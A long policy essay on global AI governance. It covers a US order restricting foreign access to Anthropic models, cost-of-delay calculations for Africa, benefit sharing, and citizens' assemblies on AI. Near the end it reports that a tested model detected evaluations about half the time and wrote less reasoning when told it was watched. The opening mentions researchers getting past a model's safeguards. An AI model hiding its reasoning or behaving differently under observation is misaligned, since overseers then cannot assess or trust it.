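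The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested other models and found that many weaker ones, including China's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is right, the order kept foreigners from a capability they could easily get elsewhere.

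People abroad lost access in rich countries as well as poor ones. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost Fable 5. *America Switched Off My AI*, a blog post from June 2026, describes a paying customer in South Africa who had used Fable 5 earlier that week and then found a message that the model might not exist, though one customer's story can't show how many people the order affected.

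India accounts for 5.8% of the use of Anthropic's chatbot, more than any country except the United States. Days before the order, Indian media reported that the country was getting access to Mythos Preview, an earlier model. The Wire's *US Govt Asks Anthropic to Suspend Foreign Access to New Models* connects that news to the order, but the order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so India did not necessarily lose access to the earlier model.

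Going without one model for less than three weeks is a small loss when the older ones still work, but uncertainty about future access is a lasting harm. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. A clinic or tax office that builds its work around an American model now has to plan for losing it.

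Richer places can at least try to become less dependent. Shortly before the shutdown, the European Commission had proposed measures meant to bring about 422 billion euros of investment in chips, data centres and software over a decade, though it had not settled who would pay. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (2026) argues that the shutdown strengthened the case for India to build its own AI. Togo does not have that option. It could use models that anyone may download, but Schindler and colleagues warn that the computers needed to run advanced ones may remain expensive and concentrated in few places.

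### Who stays ahead

The order limited who could use the models, but not how quickly Anthropic could develop the next ones. Pacing would slow development without limiting who could use the models, and its effect on poorer countries would depend on who has to slow down.

Suppose the leading country's AI scores 100 on some scale, a follower's scores 60, and both gain 10 points a year. If only the leader pauses for two years, the follower reaches 80 and the gap falls from 40 points to 20. If both pause, the gap stays at 40. If a treaty permanently bans building any system above 90 but lets the leader keep its existing one, the follower can never catch up. If the leader keeps improving its AI but stops selling it abroad, people in the follower country have to use a system that scores 60 while people in the leading country use one that scores 100.

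A government that wants to catch up in AI has reason to welcome a pause by those ahead and to oppose a permanent limit for everyone. But a limit that exempts followers would fail if they could also build dangerous systems. Most countries in the Global South are not close to building such systems, so access and delay matter more to them than their place in the race.

### How much danger a delay must remove

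Schindler and colleagues estimate that AI could add about 4% to Sub-Saharan Africa's output over ten years. They multiply the share of work that AI can affect by the share of firms that adopt it and by the savings on that work. To use invented numbers, if AI can help with 20% of tasks, and 10% of firms use it and save 10% on those tasks, productivity rises by 0.2%. Doubling all three numbers raises the gain eightfold, to 1.6%. They do this calculation for each sector and then add the effect of extra investment.

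The 4% is for rapid adoption. Under current conditions, they expect productivity to rise by only 0.2% and output by 0.4%.

Suppose the gain of 4% grows evenly, so that output is 0.4% higher in the first year, 0.8% in the second and 4% in the tenth. Over the decade, the gains add up to 22% of one year's output. If the gains start two years later, only the first eight steps fall within the decade, and they add up to 14.4%, so the delay costs 7.6% of one year's output. In general, if the gain grows by *g* a year, a delay of *d* years costs *g* × [55 − (10 − *d*)(11 − *d*)/2], where 55 is the sum of the numbers from 1 to 10.

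Suppose a catastrophe would cost the region five years' output, or 500% of one year's. The delay pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 7.6/500, or about 1.5 percentage points. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Cost of delay, in % of one year's output | Reduction in risk needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 7.6 | 1.5 |
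| AI adds only 0.4% to output | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| Delay lasts five years | 16 | 3.2 |
| Catastrophe costs one year's output | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Catastrophe costs 20 years' output | 7.6 | 0.38 |
| Only a quarter of the gain is delayed | 1.9 | 0.38 |
| AI doubles output in ten years | 190 | 38 |

The last row is less absurd than it may look. A World Bank report in August 2026 said that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they quickly improved power supplies, internet connections and skills. Even at 1% a year, a century of growth would multiply output by 2.7. If the World Bank's more hopeful scenario is right, a delay would therefore have to bring a large gain in safety to be worthwhile.

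However, the IMF estimate suggests that a pause in training new models would cost Africa much less than the starting case implies. Schindler and colleagues stress that the region doesn't need the most advanced AI to benefit. Farmers who receive AI advice by text message have already increased their yields and incomes by more than 10%, and a pause in training would not end those services. The main obstacles are a lack of electricity, internet access and skills. Restricting access to existing models would be more harmful than a pause, because it would delay benefits that are already available.

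The study projects that, under current conditions, AI will raise productivity by about 1% in Europe and the Americas, five times as much as in Africa. If so, delaying AI would cost Africans a smaller share of their income than it would cost Europeans, though each lost dollar would probably hurt Africans more.

The calculation covers only the first ten years. If the gain stopped growing at 4%, the delayed region would catch up in year 12, with a total loss of 8%. If the gain kept growing by 0.4 points a year, the region would lose another 0.8% for each further year it stayed behind, and after 30 years the required reduction in risk would be about 4.7 points. Giving less weight to distant losses would lower that figure.

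Output is also a poor measure of the harm when people die, whether in a catastrophe or while waiting for a medicine. Most importantly, nobody knows how much a two-year delay would reduce the risk. A delay might reduce it considerably if researchers used the time to make AI safer, and not at all if the same catastrophe merely happened two years later.

### Positions at the United Nations

Governments described these costs differently at the United Nations in September 2026. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his country took calls for pacing seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). He feared that a few countries or companies would use a slowdown to control access. This fear was reasonable three months after the order to Anthropic,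 even though that order had nothing to do with pacing.

Nigeria's speech was more impatient. Vice-President Kashim Shettima, delivering it for the president, said his country refused to surrender its technological future "to paranoia", though he acknowledged that AI could serve war as well as medicine, schools and farming. Schindler and colleagues estimate that Nigeria is among the five African countries with the largest gains in productivity, so it has more to lose from a delay than most of its neighbours.

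India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and decide how to use them. This is a natural position for a country that could build competitive systems and would lose from a rule that preserved the current ranking. It offers less to countries that could not build such models even if everyone recognised their right to do so.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo spoke more about the gap between countries. Its prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, supported a proposed fund for building capacity and mentioned her country's cobalt, which the AI industry needs. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reported that the country's foreign minister said developing countries must not be merely users of technology, or recipients of rules, that others had designed. Mia Mottley of Barbados made the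 same request in more general terms, saying that every state should have the opportunity to shape the rules because AI will affect them all.

Global South countries did not take a common position on pacing. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposed regulating AI in advance and promised companies limited liability for their AI agents. This put him closer to Donald Trump, who has called the risks of AI a hoax, than to Pakistan. Most of the other countries could probably accept some restraint on AI companies if it did not also restrict what their own people could use or build, but their speakers did not say how much danger they would tolerate in return.

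In the written consultation before the Geneva meeting, governments had likewise put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high, according to IT-Online. Governments may have been thinking of people who lack electricity now, but they also had their own interest, since much of any capacity-building money would pass through them.

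A ranking does not measure how much of one goal a group would give up for another. Some organisations outside government clearly wanted both. In GSA (2026), the Global South Alliance asked for effective financing, a plan for building capacity, and meaningful participation for civil society. It also wanted the United Nations to distinguish civil society groups from companies, which have far more power and access.

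### Sharing the benefits

*Benefit sharing* gives countries without leading AI companies access to AI systems or computing power, or income from them. Its supporters hope it will make restraint fairer and easier to accept. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) sets out a roadmap in which governments would negotiate common tests for advanced models and link them to fairer access. This would give poorer countries a reason to support the tests even if they prioritized development.

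The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) bases its claim on past injustice and asks governments to adopt the climate principle of *common but differentiated responsibilities*. Under this principle, all countries share a duty, but those that did more of the damage or can afford more have to do more. The Montreal Protocol similarly gave developing countries ten extra years to cut CFCs. For AI, countries could have different obligations to pay for safety tests and capacity-building, though it would make no sense to give some of them ten extra years to build a dangerous system.

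Compensation for a delay could be expensive. If Sub-Saharan Africa's output is about $2 trillion a year, the loss in the starting case is about $150 billion, or fifty times the $3 billion that Guterres initially wants for his fund. If AI would add only 0.4% to output, the loss is $15 billion. Africans would also benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe, so a delay that reduced it by more than 1.5 percentage points would leave the region better off even without payment. The argument for paying would then be that the costs and benefits of restraint should be shared fairly.

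Sharing the technology can also increase the risk of harm. A model that helps a hospital find weaknesses in its software can help a criminal find them too, and each new group of users includes people who might misuse it. Anthropic believes that probably no model's safeguards can ever fully resist attempts to get around them.

The objection does not apply when governments share money, power lines or training for nurses, because these give nobody a new way to attack a bank. Schindler and colleagues say that Sub-Saharan Africa most lacks electricity, connections and skills. The first African projects under a benefit-sharing agreement could therefore do much good without involving any dangerous model.

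Developers can share access to advanced models without handing over the models themselves. Users send requests over the internet, and the developer can block dangerous ones and exclude people who keep making them. Developers can also give trusted defenders more powerful versions, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. This would be especially useful in countries with few security experts, because criminals may obtain similar tools whether or not defenders have them. But Anthropic requires its partners to meet security standards, which the institutions most in need of help may be least able to meet.

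Supervised access is safer because the company can withdraw it, but this also leaves the recipient dependent on the company and its government. An international agreement could limit the grounds for withdrawal, require notice and let a neutral body hear complaints. Such rules would have made it harder for the United States to cut off all foreigners, but it would have had to agree to the rules first. A country with its own copy of a model and the computers to run it would be much more independent, but nobody could take the copy back if the model proved dangerous.

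## What happens when ordinary people deliberate about AI

The ministers who spoke about AI at the United Nations may not have expressed the views of people at home. An opinion poll can show what people think, but many have never had a reason to consider who should test an AI system or who should pay for a delay. A citizens' assembly gives a small, randomly chosen group several days to study such a question and agree on recommendations. A *deliberative poll* gives a larger group a weekend of discussion and measures how their opinions change. Researchers have used both methods on questions about AI, and AI companies have tried quicker ways of consulting the public.

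### Forty people in Lausanne

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends discussing AI at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers recruited them by letter, using 7,000 random addresses from the Federal Statistical Office. Of the people who received a letter, 734 filled in a questionnaire, and 177 of these were willing and able to attend all four days.

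The organisers then drew 40 of the volunteers in a weighted lottery, which gives people different chances of being picked so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and political views. If too many graduates volunteer, for example, each graduate gets a lower chance. When someone dropped out, the organisers drew a replacement the same way.

The weighting helped correct the educational imbalance among volunteers. People with a university-level education made up 44% of those who answered the questionnaire, 49% of the volunteers and 37.5% of the assembly. But the volunteers were only 2.5% of the people contacted, and a lottery among volunteers cannot represent those who stayed away. Those people may care less about AI or distrust universities more, and the weighting could not correct for these differences because nobody measured them.

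The members alternated between small groups and meetings of all 40:

- On the first day, they agreed on rules for the discussion, heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, and talked with two members of the Swiss parliament.
- On the second day, they heard more experts, discussed their hopes and worries, and voted on which problems mattered most. This left eight clusters of problems.
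- On the third day, they reduced the eight to five and set goals for each.
- On the fourth day, they wrote proposals, debated them together and settled some disagreements by vote. Everyone could follow changes to the wording on a large screen.

The assembly produced 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, an independent audit body, a label for work made by humans, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. In a preamble, members also asked for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions by themselves.

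In a survey at the end, members rated the organisers' neutrality at more than 9 out of 11, though this only means that they noticed no bias. They also became more favourable to AI on average. The EPFL AI Center hosted the assembly, helped to pay for it and provided its main expert, and one of the proposals asks for lasting public funding for AI research at EPFL and other universities. This does not prove that anyone steered the members, since 57% of the people who answered the earlier questionnaire already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies.

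No authority has to respond to the proposals. EPFL AI Center describes them as material to inform academic and political debate.

### How much a small group can represent

A small group can differ a lot from the population by chance, even when a perfect lottery selects its members. Suppose half of a country's people want to ban some use of AI. In about 19 out of 20 random groups of 40, the share in favour of a ban will be between 35% and 65%. For groups of 1,000, the range is 47% to 53%. A vote of 22 to 18 in an assembly is therefore very weak evidence of what the whole country would want.

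Random selection can also leave out small minorities entirely. If 2% of the population belong to some group, such as data workers, the chance that a random assembly of *n* people includes none of them is 0.98 to the power of *n*, or about 45% for 40 people and 12% for 105. Organisers can reserve places for such a group, but only if they know in advance that it matters.

An assembly is more useful for producing proposals and reasons than for measuring opinion. Deliberative polls are better for measuring opinion because they involve more people, but they are less useful for producing proposals and reasons because participants have less time and work from a list of proposals that somebody else has written.

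### Meta's deliberative poll

In October 2023, Meta worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioral Insights Team, a consultancy, to hold a forum on how AI chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. YouGov assigned 3,974 of these to the forum and 1,502 to a *control group*, whose members answered the same two surveys but did not deliberate. In total, 1,545 people took part in the forum, and 1,108 members of the control group completed both surveys.

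Participants received arguments for and against 38 proposals, which an advisory committee had checked. They discussed the proposals by video in small groups, each in their own country's language. Software ran the meetings by managing the queue of speakers, prompting people who had said nothing and stepping in when someone was rude. Each group also wrote questions for experts with competing views, who answered them in larger sessions. Participants answered the survey again individually after the weekend and did not have to agree on a joint text.

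The control group helps separate the effect of deliberation from everything else that happened between the two surveys. If, to use invented numbers, support for a rule rises from 50% to 58% among participants and from 50% to 53% in the control group, deliberation accounts for five of the eight points, and the other three might come from the news. This works only if the two groups are otherwise alike. In this study, 39% of the people invited to the forum took part, while 74% of the control group finished, and people who spend a weekend discussing chatbots may differ from people who only fill in a second questionnaire.

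After deliberating, participants in all four countries were more likely to say that AI has a positive impact. The share rose from 50% to 54% in the United States, from 56% to 61% in Germany, from 66% to 75% in Spain and from 78% to 82% in Brazil. These figures compare participants' answers before and after deliberation and do not subtract any change in the control group. But in Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data also rose, by more than 11 points.

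Chang and colleagues' claim that the participants were highly representative of the four populations is doubtful, because about 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. In the United States, the Pew Research Center found in February 2024 that only 23% of adults had ever used ChatGPT. YouGov's panels consist of people who have signed up to answer surveys online, and adjusting for age, gender and education does not make up for the lack of people who avoid computers. This may not have affected the results much, since users and non-users held mostly similar views, though non-users were more cautious.

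### Other trials by AI companies

Also in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. Participants could suggest rules and vote on each other's suggestions online. Anthropic then trained a model on the result. In the August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore writes that the model was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own rules. The direct effect on Anthropic's products was small. According to the documentation for its Claude 3 models, the company added one principle from the experiment, about being accessible to people with disabilities.

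OpenAI's programme that year, Democratic Inputs to AI, chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and paid them to develop methods of collecting public input. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have done.

In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world on how its models should respond to difficult requests, and compared their answers with its own written rules. It reported that people mostly agreed with the rules, and it changed some of those they disagreed with. The Collective Intelligence Project has run a series of Global Dialogues, in which people from dozens of countries answer questions about AI and vote on each other's answers. Later in 2025, several companies, including Meta, joined Stanford's lab in a deliberative forum on AI agents in India and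 the United States. Participants were more willing to let agents handle low-risk tasks than medical or financial ones.

In Anthropic's largest effort, an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 users of the company's chatbot how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. The interviews took place in one week, across 159 countries and 70 languages. The users did not deliberate, because none of them heard what the others thought or had to answer their arguments.

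| Trial | Participants | Subject | Effect on a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Rules for a model | One principle adopted |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Ten teams | Methods of public input | No clear effect |
| Meta's forum, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | Behaviour of chatbots | Advisory |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | More than 1,000 people worldwide | Behaviour of models | Some rules changed |
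| Forum on agents, 2025 | People in India and the United States | Behaviour of AI agents | Advisory |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 users | Uses and hopes | No decision at stake |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | 40 residents | Swiss AI policy | Advisory |

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its models. Landemore notes that a small internal team wrote it, with contributions from the model and a few outside experts but none from the tens of millions of people who use the models. The company had shown in 2023 that it could involve the public in this work, so it could at least have explained why it didn't again.

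### Participation for show

Critics suspect that companies hold such consultations mainly to look democratic. OpenAI's survey does best on the two questions of the tokenism test, because the company changed some rules and announced which ones. But OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on, and outsiders mostly have to rely on its account. The interviews with 81,000 users could hardly have changed a result, because Anthropic had not linked them to a specific decision.

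The choice of subject is a more serious limitation. Meta's participants considered whether people should be allowed to use chatbots for romantic relationships. None of the companies in the table asked the public whether to train a more powerful model or how much risk of catastrophe to accept. Like the mothers who asked for playgrounds, participants could choose only among the options they were given. Members of the Swiss assembly chose their own five issues, which shows that a sponsor does not have to control the agenda so tightly. People also have views on the larger questions. In the survey before the assembly, 63% were very or extremely worried that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable.

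Companies can partly defend consulting the public about how chatbots behave but not about how much danger to accept. Users know from experience when a chatbot is rude or misleading, so it makes sense to ask them about that. It would also be odd for a company to let 1,000 Americans decide how much danger everyone else should accept, even if its executives have no better claim to decide.

That defence does not help people outside the sample. Meta chose the four countries for its 2023 forum. All four have many Meta users, and only Brazil is in the Global South. Anthropic interviewed people in 159 countries, but everyone it interviewed already used its product. A farmer who has never used a chatbot and a data worker without an account could not take part, although both belong to the affected public. Users may also view AI more favourably than other people do, since those who dislike it tend to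 stop using it.

### Assemblies for the whole world

No global citizens' assembly has yet dealt with AI, but two have dealt with climate change. Most citizens' assemblies begin with a government or parliament that wants advice, but civil society started the first global one in 2021 (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). It brought together 100 people from 49 countries, who met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks.

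A second assembly met between January and March 2026 to discuss food and climate, with 105 members from more than 60 countries. No one has a list of the world's addresses, so the organisers started with a map. In *The Civic Assembly*, the Global Citizens' Assembly describes how an algorithm picked random points, choosing more where more people live and slightly favouring countries especially vulnerable to climate change. Near each point, the organisers looked for a trusted local organisation to act as a *community host*. The host recruited five to ten candidates, and another algorithm chose one from each place so that the group resembled the world's population in gender, age and education.

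With 105 hosts, this produces between 525 and 1,050 candidates. But a host can only recruit people it can reach and persuade. In 2021, organisers also wanted the assembly to reflect the proportion of people who do not consider climate change a global crisis, but hosts had trouble finding any. In *The Global Climate Assembly*, De Pryck, Chalaye and colleagues suggest that this may be why nobody in the discussions they studied argued against climate science. An assembly on AI might have similar difficulty finding people who think the dangers are exaggerated, since such people have little reason to spend weeks discussing those dangers.

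One hundred places are also very few for the whole world. In 2026 there was one member for about 78 million people, so without adjustment, Togo would have a member in roughly one assembly out of eight. De Pryck and colleagues point out that in 2021 only one member came from a small island state. That was about right by population, because these states have around 65 million inhabitants, less than 1% of humanity, but it looks much too low if places should depend on how much people have to lose from rising seas.

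### Translation, internet access and authority

English was the common language in 2021. Members who did not speak it had interpreters and translated documents, but they had to wait for each remark to be interpreted and found it harder to join in. Many felt intimidated and thought native speakers dominated. Hosts arranged internet access for the many members who had none, sometimes in the host's own home. But because of time zones, some sessions fell at night, when some women could not safely walk to a connection.

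The organisers of the 2026 assembly assigned members to working groups by time zone. This makes the hours more reasonable, but members spend less time with people from other parts of the world, who may be the ones they most need to hear. Each member again had a host for translation and practical help. The hosts had support too, for example from the British charity Community Organisers, which recruited hosts in North America and the United Kingdom. Both assemblies paid members for their time.

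Of the 2021 assembly's members, 77% came from the Global South, but most of the people who designed the process did not. Six of the ten in the central team came from Europe, and five of the nine on the committee that helped choose experts and information were based in Europe or North America. The agenda focused on cutting emissions, with little attention to adaptation or loss and damage, both major concerns for poorer countries. De Pryck and colleagues think the organisers' choice of evidence may explain this. A similar team could easily produce an assembly on AI that discusses catastrophe at length and hardly mentions electricity or access to models.

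Members also tended to treat the sessions as lessons. They had a lot to learn in little time, and many saw experts and facilitators as teachers they should not contradict. One facilitator felt that people were just rephrasing what they had been told. AI is at least as technical as climate science, and its experts disagree more about the dangers, so deference to whoever is presenting would be a larger problem.

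### What became of the recommendations

The 2021 assembly presented a declaration at the climate conference in Glasgow that November. António Guterres and several British and Scottish leaders praised the project, but no country endorsed it, and the declaration led to no agenda item or decision. The assembly was still meeting in December, after the conference had ended. De Pryck and colleagues found only 56 online articles in English about the assembly over more than two years, 18 of them in Global South media. Even many civil society groups had not heard of it.

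One reason was that the assembly had no formal link to the negotiations. *Analysing the Global Assembly's influence* (Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a future assembly build links with several institutions, with ideas travelling in both directions. But if a link is too close, the institution can use the assembly to support what it already wanted. The paper discusses an Australian energy panel that was formally connected to a parliamentary committee. Committee members could revise their views after hearing from the citizens, but the citizens could not revise theirs after hearing from the committee. Meta's forum was closely linked to the company that could act on its results, while the 2021 assembly was independent and had almost nobody to act on its results.

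The organisers of the second assembly tried to correct this by working with Brazil's government, which presided over the 2025 climate conference. The assembly adopted 22 recommendations, each with at least 85% support. Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026) reports that members wanted at least three-quarters of farm subsidies to reward sustainable practices. Support for protecting forests while phasing down industrial production of animal food rose by 29 percentage points during the discussions. The author, Rich Wilson, works for the Iswe Foundation, one of the organisers. He takes the shift as a sign that people reach this position on their own when they have time and evidence. Without a control group or an account of what the experts told members, however, it is hard to say what changed their minds.

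Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective* reports that the organisers presented the recommendations to policymakers and journalists at London Climate Action Week in June. Brazil had joined a coalition that supports the process. In November, governments at the next climate conference, in Antalya, failed to agree on a main political text because of disputes over issues such as fossil fuels, according to Common Dreams' *'COP31 Was a Colossal Failure'*. Even a well-connected assembly will find it hard to influence governments that cannot agree among themselves.

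### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore thinks that an ideal global assembly on AI would take years to organise and that there may not be enough time. She therefore proposes starting with something quick and replacing it with something better as time allows.

In the quickest tier, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Software would combine the answers into a short draft constitution for AI within months. ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, so companies can reach more people in a week than any government can. The next tier would be an online discussion among people from around the world, facilitated by AI systems, in which participants would test the draft and correct its reasoning. The slowest tier would be local and national assemblies in every country, with referendums where possible.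 A final global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations, could then approve, amend or replace the earlier texts.

The constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but campaigners and courts have cited for decades. She also expects consequences for countries and companies that refuse to take part, such as exclusion from joint safety research.

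Landemore concedes that a draft from chatbot users would have limited legitimacy, but answers that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected this. But such corrections can take a very long time. Switzerland adopted its federal constitution in 1848 and did not let women vote in national elections until 1971. People who are still offline would have no part in the first draft, and she herself argues that decisions about AI cannot wait.

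The software may also distort what people say. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading AI models with a survey of values in 88 countries. The models' answers were often more extreme than the average person's, in some cases more secular or individualist than those of any society, and they narrowed the range of moral opinion. A summary can also narrow that range without containing anything false. Suppose 60% of users care most about personal privacy, and 40% want data to stay in their country and serve its development. A summary that gives only the most common view leaves out the 40%, even if they are the majority in Africa and India.

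Landemore suggests publishing results by region and letting several models debate the draft, so readers can see which positions each model took and abandoned. Both would help, but the same few companies would still ask the questions, hold the answers and control the models. These companies have an interest in hearing that people want more AI. It would be safer for an independent body to write the questions and keep the original answers, so researchers could check the summaries against those answers.

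The order of the tiers also creates a risk, because whoever writes the first draft decides what later participants will debate, much as the early lessons in 2021 shaped the discussions that followed. Landemore hopes the slower tiers will take over before the draft becomes hard to change. If companies and governments have already endorsed it, a final assembly may struggle to start again.

### The case for deliberating locally

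Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025) argued earlier, in *The case for local and regional public engagement in governing artificial intelligence*, that organisers should fund local and regional deliberation instead of one global assembly. Their main reason is that no global public authority has the power to carry out an assembly's recommendations. They also find global results too vague. The 2021 global assembly's declaration consisted of seven general statements, including that governments should affirm and enforce the Paris Agreement.

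Vagueness may be avoidable, since the 2026 assembly had a narrower question and gave a figure for farm subsidies. The point about authority is harder to answer. A city can decide how its hospitals use AI, and a university can set rules for students and teachers, so citizens can see whether anyone follows their advice. Verhulst and Chwalisz add that local people know the circumstances in which a system will operate and are more likely to trust a local process. They count 153 local initiatives on AI in one database, though these have not necessarily worked.

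They do not reject global governance, and Landemore also wants local assemblies, so the two sides mainly disagree about where to begin. Some plans combine local and global deliberation. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) describes a "distributed dialogue", in which partners hold local discussions in a common format and a global report combines the results. Another of its options would have citizen panels contribute to scientific reports and summits. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI now publishes such reports, so at least one existing body could receive these contributions.

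In February 2025, a coalition that includes Britain, France and Switzerland announced plans for local dialogues and a deliberative poll on AI with 10,000 people in more than 100 countries, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Coalition launched at AI Summit to advance citizens' perspectives*. In spring 2026, the Swiss foreign ministry, Iswe and Connected by Data began designing a "citizens track" for the United Nations' dialogue on AI. Connected by Data reports that participants at the first workshop worried that the track would reach only people who already had the time, money and interest, and that they wanted to involve communities in the Global South where companies are building data centres.

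Local deliberation can work in communities like these because a town or a court can refuse a data centre, as residents of Cerrillos in Chile found. It works less well for decisions about training and releasing advanced AI. Verhulst and Chwalisz also propose citizens' assemblies for European Union policy. Because the EU can enforce its rules on developers, such an assembly could influence them more than either of the global assemblies influenced climate policy, but only Europeans would be eligible for selection by lottery.

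## Whether participation of the climate kind can work for advanced AI

In September 2026, António Guterres repeatedly linked AI to climate change. He first named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as existential threats (Global Issues, *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly*, 2026). The following week he told the United Nations that AI and the climate crisis were "chapters of the same story, the story of power". The Straits Times reports that he wanted developing countries to have an equal voice in both. He also asked leaders to prepare for "responsible pacing" under independent oversight, according to *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech* (Slodkowski, 2026).

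Donald Trump also made the comparison, but to dismiss both dangers. He told the Assembly that the people who had predicted global warming would kill everyone were now predicting the same of AI. Chesterman accepts both dangers and finds the comparison discouraging, because governments still struggle to act on climate change even though it is slow and scientists largely agree about it, whereas AI moves fast and experts do not agree.

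Guterres did not set out a full argument, but one can reconstruct it as follows. Participation in climate decisions has helped to share burdens without giving up protection. The conditions that allowed this also hold for advanced AI, so participation can work there too.

Some climate decisions fit this description. The farmers' mounds in the Overdiepse Polder made room for the river and still saved eight farms. But most of the good examples are local and concern adaptation. Helping a Kenyan bank defend itself against AI-assisted attacks is similar to local adaptation, such as building a dike. Slowing AI down is more like cutting emissions, because it would reduce the danger for everyone wherever it happened, and governments have a poor record of agreeing on emissions.

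Seven conditions seem to explain why participation worked where it did:

1. People understand the hazard well enough to debate it.
2. They have time to do so.
3. An identifiable decision-maker exists, and something can bind it.
4. The affected people hold something that others need.
5. Compensation can make up for the losses.
6. Participants can see the relevant facts.
7. Mistakes stay local, and somebody can reverse them.

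These conditions come from a few cases, so a decision about AI may not need to meet all of them. Malawi had nothing to bargain with when it joined the Montreal Protocol, but it got the terms that India and China had won.

### A danger that experts cannot measure

The farmers in the Overdiepse Polder knew the river would flood their fields about once in 25 years. Nobody has a comparable figure for the risks of AI. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI ends humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20%, but this is a personal judgement. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) notes that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds above which a model calls for extra caution, but that they have no common benchmark. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, compares this to regulating road safety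 without crash tests or an agreed definition of a car.

Testing may also be getting harder. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that researchers who tested OpenAI's Astra model found that it could tell about half the time that it was in a test. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

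This uncertainty affects the debate about burdens as well as the debate about safety. In the starting case of the earlier calculation for Sub-Saharan Africa, a two-year delay was worthwhile if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by more than 1.5 percentage points. Two people who agree completely about fairness could still vote differently on that delay because they estimate the risk differently. Someone who puts the risk at 20% would accept the delay if it removed more than about a thirteenth of the risk, while someone who puts it at 1% would reject the delay even if it removed all of the risk.

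However, people can sometimes agree on precautions without agreeing on how likely harm is. In 1976, Harvard wanted to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different species. The mayor feared a plague, and leading scientists argued in public on both sides. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) describes how the city appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer. After months of hearings, the board let the research go ahead with safeguards.

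The Cambridge case shows that lay people can reach a sensible decision about a danger that divides experts, but not that they add much to what experts would have decided. The board's safeguards closely resembled those that scientists had already proposed at a conference in Asilomar, California. Its decision also looks sensible partly because no epidemic followed. The board had the backing of a city that could refuse the laboratory, which no panel on AI has had so far.

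### Yearly meetings and faster progress

The concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rises by less than 1% a year, so what a citizens' assembly learns about the climate in January is still true in December. AI changes much faster. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that this time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Several later estimates, including one by Anthropic, put the doubling time at about four months.

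If the length doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*T*) in *m* months. The table applies this to several forms of participation.

| Process | Approximate duration | Growth if doubling takes seven months | Growth if doubling takes four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global citizens' assembly of 2026 | 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| French citizens' convention on climate | 9 months | 2.4 times | 4.8 times |
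| From the UN dialogue in Geneva to the next one in New York | 10 months | 2.7 times | 5.7 times |
| Framework that Guterres wants within a year | 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |

Task length does not measure danger, and METR considers its estimates for the newest systems unreliable. But the general problem does not depend on exact figures. Governments agreed to create the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage ten days before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and four years later the fund had not paid anyone.

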